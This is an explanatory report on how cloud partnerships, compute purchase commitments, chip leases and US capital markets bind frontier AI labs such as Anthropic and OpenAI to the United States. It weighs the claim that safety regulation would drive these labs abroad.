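# How cloud partnerships and US capital markets tie frontier AI labs to the United States

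## What it means for an AI lab to be tied to the United States

Most of the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are American. They run their models mostly in US data centres and raise most of their money in the United States. Lawmakers in several countries and US states have written or proposed safety rules for these companies, such as requirements to test models before release, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Opponents often argue that strict rules would push the companies to laxer countries, so the stricter country would lose the industry without becoming safer. Others reply that the companies depend too heavily on American chips, cloud providers and investors to leave. The two sides disagree about how strongly these companies are tied to the United States, and those ties take several forms that are easy to confuse.

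A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The group changes, but the list of people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 gives a rough idea of who belongs. The statement asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, and Fortune (2026) named senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among the more than 1,200 employees who signed it. Elon Musk's xAI usually counts too. *Compute* means the specialised chips that labs use to train their models and serve them to customers, and the data centres and power that run those chips. A *hyperscaler* is one of the largest cloud companies, which rent compute to others. In this report, the hyperscalers are Microsoft, Amazon and Google. *Regulatory arbitrage* means moving an activity to a place with weaker rules to escape stricter ones.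 A lab could do this without moving its headquarters, for example by training a model abroad.

### The claim that rules drive labs abroad

In a March 2025 submission to the White House's science and technology office, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, listed China's strategic advantages. One was the chance to benefit from regulatory arbitrage created by individual American states passing their own AI laws. Lehane argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so American labs would face burdens that their Chinese rivals escape. Abiri (2025), in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports the submission more broadly, as a warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, a claim the article opposes. Lehane's argument does not involve labs relocating, and it does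 not depend on China having no AI rules. China does have such rules, and Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, count more than 700 generative AI models that had completed a compulsory government filing there by the end of 2025.

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that SB 1047, a California bill, would lead the state's engineers and entrepreneurs to seek opportunity elsewhere. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to test them for safety, limit any significant risks they found and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so the prediction was never tested. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. A lab that leaves California for Texas is still in the United States,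 and a warning about one state's law is weak evidence about what a federal law would do.

OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) gives the fullest account of how restrictive rules could push AI development abroad. It argues that data centres tie up capital for many years, so companies build them where the law clearly permits what they plan to do, and researchers then gather where the training happens. A country with restrictive rules loses the investment first and the talent afterwards. However, OpenAI was writing about copyright, not safety. Anthropic's warning from the same spring that US developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", which Abiri quotes, was about a shortage of electricity. Abiri also sets out the opponents' more general case against regulation: compliance takes money away from research, official review delays releases, and investors prefer places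 that promise "regulatory clarity". The evidence includes a survey in which 43 percent of British start-up founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country, although a start-up has far less to move than a frontier lab.

*Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were calling for safety measures, while critics warned of damage to innovation and of competition from China. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Washington was in no hurry to act.

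Critics of the exit claim give different reasons for doubting it. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, argues that the president could use existing legal powers to stop a departure, and probably would. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* emphasises compute and capital markets, which no group of allied democracies can match in the next few years. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called the exit warning a "tired argument" because the bill would have covered any company that served Californians, wherever it had its headquarters, as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*. A lab might therefore be unable to leave, be unwilling to give up US compute and capital, or leave and find that the rule still applied. Any one of these would be enough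 for a critic's case, but each depends on a different connection between the lab and the state.

How much a lab would gain from regulatory arbitrage also depends on the gap between US rules and those abroad. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state measures share core priorities with rules abroad.

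### The hooks by which a state reaches a lab

A government can regulate a company only if it has something to act on, such as an office it can search or an account it can freeze. Each such connection is a *hook*. Some hooks let officials order, forbid or punish what a lab does with its models while the lab stays where it is. Others make leaving expensive but give officials no control over what the lab does with its models.

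**Place of incorporation.** The law of the place where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, such as its directors' duties and its shareholders' votes. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. Incorporation gives a state some power over who runs a lab and for what purpose, but not much over what its models may do. It also does little to keep a lab in the United States. Redwood Research says a lab would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property to be free of American control, and reincorporating abroad would move none of them.

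**Offices and staff.** A government has direct power over a lab that operates on its territory, because officials can demand records, search premises and arrest people. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. It acted under export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government later reversed its decision. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who describe the episode, conclude that such a ban shuts most engineers at the leading labs out of their own company's models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff there are foreign-born. That figure doesn't establish the conclusion, since some foreign-born staff will have become citizens.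 The order still shows how much control the US government can exert over a lab whose staff and premises are in the United States.

Staff also make it harder for a lab to leave, though less than one might expect. Redwood Research argues that a lab could not move hundreds or thousands of people in secret, but concedes that individuals are free to go, and some already have. A commenter on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* pointed to Mistral, a French lab whose founders and many staff came from Meta and Google DeepMind.

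**Site of the data centres.** A government can inspect a building on its territory, seize what is inside, cut off the power or keep the contents from leaving. Redwood Research notes that carrying controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so a lab would need permission to move its own machines abroad. The location of the data centres therefore gives the government power over a lab's conduct and makes it harder for the lab to leave. But this applies only to compute already in place, because the next training run can happen somewhere else. *Permission to learn*, a paper from the British think tank Onward, reports that Stability AI, a London company, does all its training outside the United Kingdom, and attributes this to British copyright law. The exit claim is most convincing in cases like this, where a company moves its training abroad without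 moving its address. Copyright may not be the whole explanation, because developers also have to train where there are enough chips.

**Nationality of the cloud and chip suppliers.** American cloud companies answer to the US government even for data centres they run abroad, and chip makers elsewhere rely on American equipment and software. US officials can therefore put pressure on a lab by telling its suppliers to stop serving it. A supplier cannot easily make a lab test a model more carefully, but the threat of being cut off may still make the lab comply. A lab could move to Europe and keep renting American data centres, as one commenter on the Redwood Research essay objected, but its cloud supplier would still be under American law. Leicht expects that Washington would restrict a departed lab's remote access to American chips, but also observes that it has left such access open to Chinese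 customers, so the prediction depends on political will.

Suppliers can also bring a lab to the government's attention. The June export controls came after Amazon's chief executive warned the Treasury Secretary about security, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Amazon sells Anthropic much of the compute Anthropic uses and owns part of the company.

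**Investors and the stock exchange** mainly make it harder for a lab to leave. Leicht, writing in early 2026 as Anthropic prepared to go public, argued that moving abroad would force the company to start over with underwriters and investors and to list on an exchange with less capital, while OpenAI went public first. A listing also gives securities regulators one power over a lab's conduct, which is to police what it tells investors. They can punish a lab for misleading investors about a model's risks, but they cannot order it to hold the model back.

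Financial ties give the US government more leverage over a lab if it tries to leave. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research thinks that almost any relocation would involve such a transaction, and that presidents have interpreted "threat" broadly enough to cover the loss of a frontier lab.

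**Customers.** A government can set conditions for selling to people in its territory, wherever the lab is based. This was Wiener's point about SB 1047. The European Union relies on the same power. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) described itself as the first US AI company to announce that it would sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. This power does nothing to keep a lab's headquarters in place, but a lab that moves can escape the conditions only by giving up the market. OpenAI's chief executive was referring to giving up a market when he said in May 2023, in a Reuters report that Abiri cites, that the company might leave the EU if its rules proved too hard. These debates often use "leave" both for this and for moving a company. The power also depends on the size of the market. A lab might abandon a small country rather than retrain a model for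 it, but it could hardly abandon the United States.

### Three kinds of lab

How these ties affect a lab depends largely on who owns its compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division sit inside large technology companies that build their own data centres and pay for them with money from their other businesses. Neither lab can leave the United States on its own. For DeepMind to leave, Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have to sell it or move itself, and debates over safety rules seldom concern such drastic steps.

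DeepMind also shows that a lab can be based in one country and controlled from another. Its headquarters are in London, so the British government can exert influence through its offices and staff. But its owner is an American company listed in New York, which supplies its money and compute and can replace its management. US lawmakers seem to regard DeepMind as theirs to regulate. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require audits twice a year of DeepMind, despite its London headquarters, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. An American lab that moved its head office to London but kept its American owners and suppliers would be in the same position as DeepMind.

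xAI is joined to an owner of compute. Musk combined it with SpaceX, his rocket company, and the group runs its own large data centres in Tennessee. It has less need of the hyperscalers than a lab that rents, and in that respect it is freer. In another it is more firmly held, because moving it would mean splitting it from SpaceX or moving a company that launches from American soil under federal licences.

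OpenAI and Anthropic buy most of their compute from others, under commitments worth many billions of dollars, though both also have data centre projects of their own. OpenAI has the $500 billion Stargate project to build data centres in the United States, and Anthropic has a $50 billion data centre deal. The question of leaving is most pressing for these two labs because they have no parent company to forbid a move, and on paper their boards could vote for one. They also look easy to move, since they have valuable staff and software and comparatively few physical assets. The exit warnings of 2024 and 2025 came from them.

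Leicht thinks this picture is wrong about what a frontier lab is. He calls such companies "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", and gives the example of Anthropic's roughly one million Amazon chips on a single campus that draws 2.2 gigawatts, about as much power as two large nuclear reactors produce. A lab in that position owns little that ties it to one place, but it cannot operate without the compute it rents. Its ability to move depends on how long its contracts run, what it owes if it stops using the compute, and whether anyone outside the United States could supply as much.

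## Cloud contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

A cloud company that rents compute to a frontier lab usually also buys a stake in the lab and sells the lab's models to its own customers, and it may supply chips of its own design. This makes it a *strategic investor*, meaning a company that owns a stake in a lab and also sells to it, buys from it or competes with it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are strategic investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon are also strategic investors in OpenAI.

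In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, published a staff report comparing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI to Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report drew on information that the FTC had legally required the companies to provide. The investors had received equity and certain rights to share in the labs' revenue. To varying degrees, they also held exclusivity rights, which restrict where a lab may buy compute or sell its models, and consultation rights, which require a lab to consult the investor before making certain decisions. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. FTC staff worried that switching suppliers would be expensive for labs, and that the cloud companies would learn technical and commercial secrets that their rivals could not get. Some of the terms soon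 went out of date. Four days after the report came out, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new compute.

### How a partnership works

Under its April 2026 deal with Anthropic, Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, on top of about $8 billion it had invested since 2023 (Nolan 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Of that $20 billion, $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as compute capacity reaches agreed milestones (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The remaining $5 billion probably corresponds to Amazon's option to buy into Anthropic's future share sales, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* records from Amazon's accounts.

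In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's chips and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). This is a *purchase commitment*, a contract to buy a set amount of compute over years. The lab must pay for much of it even if it goes unused. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's investment comes back to it as revenue. That description fit the early partnerships better than this one. Anthropic has promised to spend at least four dollars for every dollar Amazon might now invest, so most of the money has to come from customers and other investors.

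Amazon then has to build the new capacity. A promise this large gives a cloud company reason to order chips, secure electricity and build data centres when it would not otherwise take the risk. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the new capacity at up to five gigawatts, more than twice the power draw of the campus Leicht described.

Amazon sells Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to its business customers through a service called Bedrock. Google and Microsoft also offer Claude on their clouds. Anthropic pays each cloud company a fee on these sales, which make up nearly half of Anthropic's total, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). A lab that broke with a cloud company would therefore risk losing customers as well as compute, since many businesses prefer to buy through a cloud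 account they already have.

As the last part of the bargain, Anthropic's engineers adapt its software to Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs, because programs written for one kind of chip run badly or not at all on another.

Computing capacity would be the hardest of these ties to undo. Investors can own shares in a lab wherever it is based, and engineers can rewrite its software, given time. The spending commitment is strict, but it is ultimately a debt that a rich government could help pay if it wanted the lab badly enough. Even a rich government could not quickly build five gigawatts of working data centres elsewhere. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes, and it has still consistently had less than its customers wanted.

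Buying compute late is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this compute cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under the company's long contracts. Anthropic named this expense and $2.0 billion of accounting charges for matching donations as the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic was only adding to its existing supply, and it could buy in the American market. A lab that moved abroad and lost its American capacity would have to replace nearly all of its compute.

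### What Anthropic owes the three clouds

Outsiders can examine Anthropic's commitments because the company went public in November 2026. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration document, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it three times by 17 November. The table shows Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers, as given in the 2 November amendment, and the yearly averages Sean (2026) calculated from them in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

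| Supplier | Signed | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | March 2026, later amended | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | April 2026 | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

The minimums in the three contracts total $276.2 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can end any of the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Anthropic would still owe these payments if demand for Claude were weak or if it decided to train models more slowly.

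The sums have been rising. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the Microsoft deal at $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025, alongside a Microsoft investment of up to $5 billion. The minimum in the S-1 is 50% higher than the $30 billion. Google's minimum rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the first version of the S-1 and the first amendment.

Google also supplies Anthropic with tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom, an American chip company. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed with the two companies on about five gigawatts of future TPU capacity. Some of that equipment will not belong to Google's cloud. Anthropic leases it and pays Broadcom a quarterly fee, under leases that Rijo puts at $161.2 billion in total. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written in June, described a financing of roughly $36 billion in which a company set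 up for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The TPUs would go to data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

Broadcom helps finance these leases by agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. The contract forbids Broadcom's financing from ever reaching Anthropic as cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The loan therefore ties Anthropic to a particular set of chips in a way an ordinary bank loan would not.

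The published terms do not require Anthropic to remain an American company. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments if it moved its headquarters abroad. The contracts tie it to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to the United States only because those companies are American and much of the capacity is there. The full contracts could contain stricter terms. Rijo's inventory of the documents attached to the S-1 includes a chip lease and several financing agreements but no cloud contract with any of the three companies. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did attach, including prices, revenue targets and units of capacity.

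### Why the published totals differ

News reports gave several totals for Anthropic's commitments, from under $500 billion to $900 billion. These totals overlap, so adding them would count the same contracts more than once.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) estimates Anthropic's planned compute spending at $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with leased chips. Anthropic left its own total blank in the first version of the S-1 and filled it in a week later. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the latest figure, $900.9 billion, from the amendment of 10 November.

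| Total | What it counts | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic gives the TPU figure only as an estimate and keeps it out of its table of obligations |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases from the three hyperscalers, SpaceX and smaller suppliers | Up to $120.5 billion of this is with SpaceX, and either side can cancel it early |
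| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and leases of chips | It mixes minimum payments with upper limits |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations of all kinds, nearly all for compute and infrastructure | Part of it depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet |

Kahn wrote that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. That equals the sum of the three cloud minimums in the October filing and the SpaceX figure. But the SpaceX figure is a maximum, so the total overstates the minimum Anthropic has pledged. Anthropic could end the SpaceX contracts in 2027 and owe far less.

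Forlini also reported that Anthropic signed a single $417 billion deal with various providers on 31 December 2025. This is almost certainly a misreading, because Anthropic's accounts for that date show only about $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026. 31 December 2025 is the end of the last year for which Anthropic had audited accounts, and the $417 billion is more likely the sum of many contracts, including some that Anthropic signed after that date and described in the notes to those accounts.

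Of the $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November, $213.8 billion was for arrangements that could still be terminated or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier securing financing or a permit. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that amount by September 2027. Excluding all $213.8 billion leaves $681.6 billion. The minimums in Anthropic's contracts with the three hyperscalers make up about 31 percent of the full $895.4 billion, so most of its commitments lie outside its main cloud contracts, although some of the rest also involves Google's chips.

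These commitments are very large for a company of Anthropic's size. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $22 billion a year at that pace. The cloud minimums alone average about $34 billion a year. In the twelve months from October 2026, $70.7 billion is due, more than three times the second-quarter pace of compute spending. The full $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, equals about 19 years of revenue at the second-quarter rate.

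Anthropic is betting on growth. Its revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, although its compute costs rose 77 percent, to $9.9 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. It also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share sale. It could therefore survive a bad year, but a move abroad that interrupted its service would stop its income while the bills continued, so the commitments discourage a move more strongly than their legal terms suggest.

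### Suppliers as owners and competitors

The cloud companies own large stakes in Anthropic but have almost no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A Class N share has the same economic value as an ordinary share, but its owner can vote only where the law requires it. If the owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, it generally becomes an ordinary voting share.

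Anthropic (2026) announced in November that seven companies had bought about $26.0 billion of these shares at the time of its public share sale. The buyers were Google, Microsoft and five companies that make or design chips: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC is the only one of the seven based outside the United States. Amazon did not take part, but it already had the largest disclosed position. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) puts Amazon's holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, in non-voting shares and loans that can convert into shares.

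Anthropic's agreements also cap ownership at 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google, although each investor can waive its own cap. When Amazon's older loans were due to convert into shares, $6.2 billion could not convert because it would have put Amazon over its cap, so that amount remains an interest-free loan. When the loan falls due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

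An owner without votes cannot stop Anthropic from moving, but the financing agreements give the cloud companies some influence over its plans, because the money arrives only if the business grows as agreed. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion of further financing through December 2030. The further financing depends on revenue targets and on certain compute agreements with other companies, and Google can put off payments tied to the revenue targets. Press reports in April had put Google's total at up to $40 billion. Under the terms in the October filing, the $20 billion could shrink by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the public sale, which it did in November.

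Anthropic's warnings to investors focus more on supply than on ownership. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop AI products that compete with Claude and need the same chips. Anthropic warned that these suppliers could put their own compute needs first and could use what they learn about its business to compete with it. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in an S-1, because shareholders may sue over an omission, so the warning doesn't show that any supplier has done these things. But the S-1 does include the concern about secrets that the FTC raised in 2025.

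Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could each carry on without Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic could hardly lose one of them without cutting its service. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each contract with the supplier's total revenue and got 4.1 percent for Alphabet, 2.1 percent for Microsoft and 1.5 percent for Amazon. The suppliers still have reason not to use this advantage, because doing so would put their future business and their shares in Anthropic at risk. Anthropic's commitment makes up about 19 percent of the work that AWS has under contract but has not yet delivered, by Sean's calculation, and Amazon's stake is worth more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend there. If Amazon withheld chips from Anthropic, it would damage one of its most valuable holdings.

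### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI began with much tighter restrictions. Microsoft first invested in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI could not buy compute elsewhere without Microsoft's agreement. After January 2025 Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, which let OpenAI look for another supplier but gave Microsoft the chance to provide the compute first.

In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. About half of those costs went to Microsoft, which was also a major investor in the company. Cape Fear Advisors takes these figures from the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting on OpenAI's audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified that reporting.

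On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms as part of OpenAI's restructuring, which turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, which it valued at roughly $135 billion, and kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Developers who wanted to build OpenAI's models into their own software could still get them only through Azure until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

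OpenAI used its new freedom within a week, signing a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS on 3 November 2025 for capacity built on Nvidia chips. In February 2026 it expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The deal followed the pattern of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, including the conditions on later investment.

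In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again to let OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology still ran to 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. Azure remained OpenAI's main cloud, and new products would normally launch there first.

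These changes weakened Microsoft's power over OpenAI. Microsoft can no longer veto a rival supplier, match its offer or keep OpenAI's models off a rival's cloud. The companies are still tied by Microsoft's stake, its licence and OpenAI's $250 billion purchase commitment, which is more than twice Anthropic's minimum with Amazon. But OpenAI can now make suppliers compete for its business, and a dispute with any one of them would threaten it less.

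AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, and on its figures roughly 94 percent of that is committed to three American cloud companies. OpenAI used to depend heavily on one of them and now depends heavily on several. Microsoft accounts for $250 billion and Oracle for about $300 billion. Amazon has $248 billion across OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's minimum commitment.

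AIStockWire, a market newsletter, counts contracts at face value, including upper limits, and OpenAI has no public S-1 to check its figures against. Most of OpenAI's listed contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so it may be freer to cancel than the total implies. By contrast, the newsletter marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Even a large error in any one contract would not change the suppliers' nationality.

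Under the original terms, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to rent from a foreign cloud. Since exclusivity ended, it can sign with any supplier that has enough chips, in any country, but it has signed mostly with American companies. This suggests that OpenAI's largest suppliers are American more because compute is scarce than because of contract terms.

### Software that runs on several kinds of chip

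Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Few labs are known to use so many kinds of chip at this scale. The software that makes this possible limits what any one supplier can demand, which is a good argument against the claim that Anthropic's suppliers have locked it in.

Moving a model to another supplier's chips is difficult because of the programs that run it. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, which anyone with permission can copy from one machine to another. Running it means multiplying those numbers at enormous speed across thousands of connected chips. Each kind of chip has its own memory layout, method of passing data to neighbouring chips, and compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the hardware. Engineers therefore write some of the most important routines separately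 for each kind. A program that works well on a TPU may waste most of a GPU's capacity, so a lab that has tuned everything for one supplier needs months of work before it can switch.

Anthropic does this work for several suppliers at once. It has also built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which tasks run on which chips in which cloud. Forlini reports that Anthropic says this took years of significant investment, lowers costs and reduces dependence on any single supplier. Rijo quotes the company describing all its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one part can replace another.

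Anthropic had reason to emphasise this to prospective investors, but its conduct supports the claim. From May 2026 it signed for large amounts of Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX, with which it had no earlier cloud deal of this size, and it used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter. A lab whose software worked on only one company's chips could not have started using new capacity so quickly. The FTC's concern about switching costs therefore applies less to Anthropic in 2026 than it would to a lab that had tuned its software for one cloud.

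The chips in the pool are still not perfectly interchangeable. Serving customers is easier to spread across suppliers than training, because each request is small and can go to whichever machine is free. A large training run normally stays on one kind of chip in one place or a few connected places, because thousands of chips have to exchange results many times a minute. If Amazon withdrew its capacity, then even with software that runs on other suppliers' chips, Anthropic could redirect customers' requests to Google or Microsoft only as far as those clouds had room, and Anthropic's recent history suggests that they would have little.

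The four kinds of chip also differ in how much they would help a lab that wanted to leave the United States. Trainium is available through Amazon's cloud, so software tuned for it ties a lab to Amazon. TPUs have become somewhat easier to use outside Google's cloud, as the leases through Broadcom show, but Google still controls their design. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs to cloud companies around the world, so software written for them would be the most useful to take abroad, although the GPUs are subject to US export controls. Anthropic could drop any one of its four chip designers and keep working, but all four are American, and a lab that wanted to stop using American chips would have to adapt its software to a fifth kind.

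## Computing suppliers outside the three largest clouds

Frontier labs also buy computing from companies other than Microsoft, Amazon and Google. OpenAI's largest known compute contract is with Oracle, an American software and cloud company. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX and from several *neoclouds*, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It has also begun to assemble data centres for its own use from land, power and chips that other companies own. The table lists the main contracts with outside suppliers as of November 2026.

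| Supplier | Home country | Customer and size | Where the capacity stands | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | United States | Anthropic, up to $120.5 billion | Memphis, Tennessee | Nvidia |
| Oracle | United States | OpenAI, about $300 billion | Stargate sites in the United States | Nvidia at the first site |
| CoreWeave | United States | Anthropic, about $6.8 billion | Not given in either company's SEC filings | Nvidia |
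| Lambda | United States | Anthropic, about $35 billion | Depends on a lease Lambda still had to secure | Nvidia |
| Nscale | United Kingdom | Anthropic, up to $44.6 billion | Mason County, West Virginia | Nvidia |

Four of the five suppliers are American. Nscale, the British one, is building Anthropic's capacity in West Virginia.

### SpaceX and Oracle

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all the compute at Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built before it joined SpaceX. The site held more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. When SpaceX filed to go public two weeks later, it disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The deal also covered capacity at a newer data centre, Colossus II. Both sites are in Memphis (Hawkins, *Anthropic to pay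 SpaceX $15 billion annually for AI data center access*).

Anthropic and SpaceX amended their contracts several times over the summer and autumn. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what each company had told the SEC and found that the monthly price had more than doubled, to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, more than its average yearly minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Anthropic may well spend more than those minimums, but SpaceX has become one of its main suppliers.

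These contracts are also much easier to end than the cloud contracts. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After those dates, either can leave on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the SEC that if Anthropic left, it could easily sell the capacity to others or use it for its own models. That is believable, because Google and the start-up Reflection AI also rent compute from SpaceX, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. Google needed this extra compute even though it designs its own AI chips and runs one of the world's largest clouds.

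SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. In a passage of its S-1 quoted by Willison (2026), the company described training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. Anthropic's worry that Microsoft, Amazon and Google might put their own needs first therefore also applies to SpaceX, which could do so with three months' notice. SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue if it did. A single unnamed customer, which press reports identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.0 billion.

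If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic would lose some of this capacity by early April 2027. Much of the compute that might replace it will not be ready by then. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of its conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027. So even a lab that stays in the United States and already has American replacements under contract could run short of compute for months after losing one supplier.

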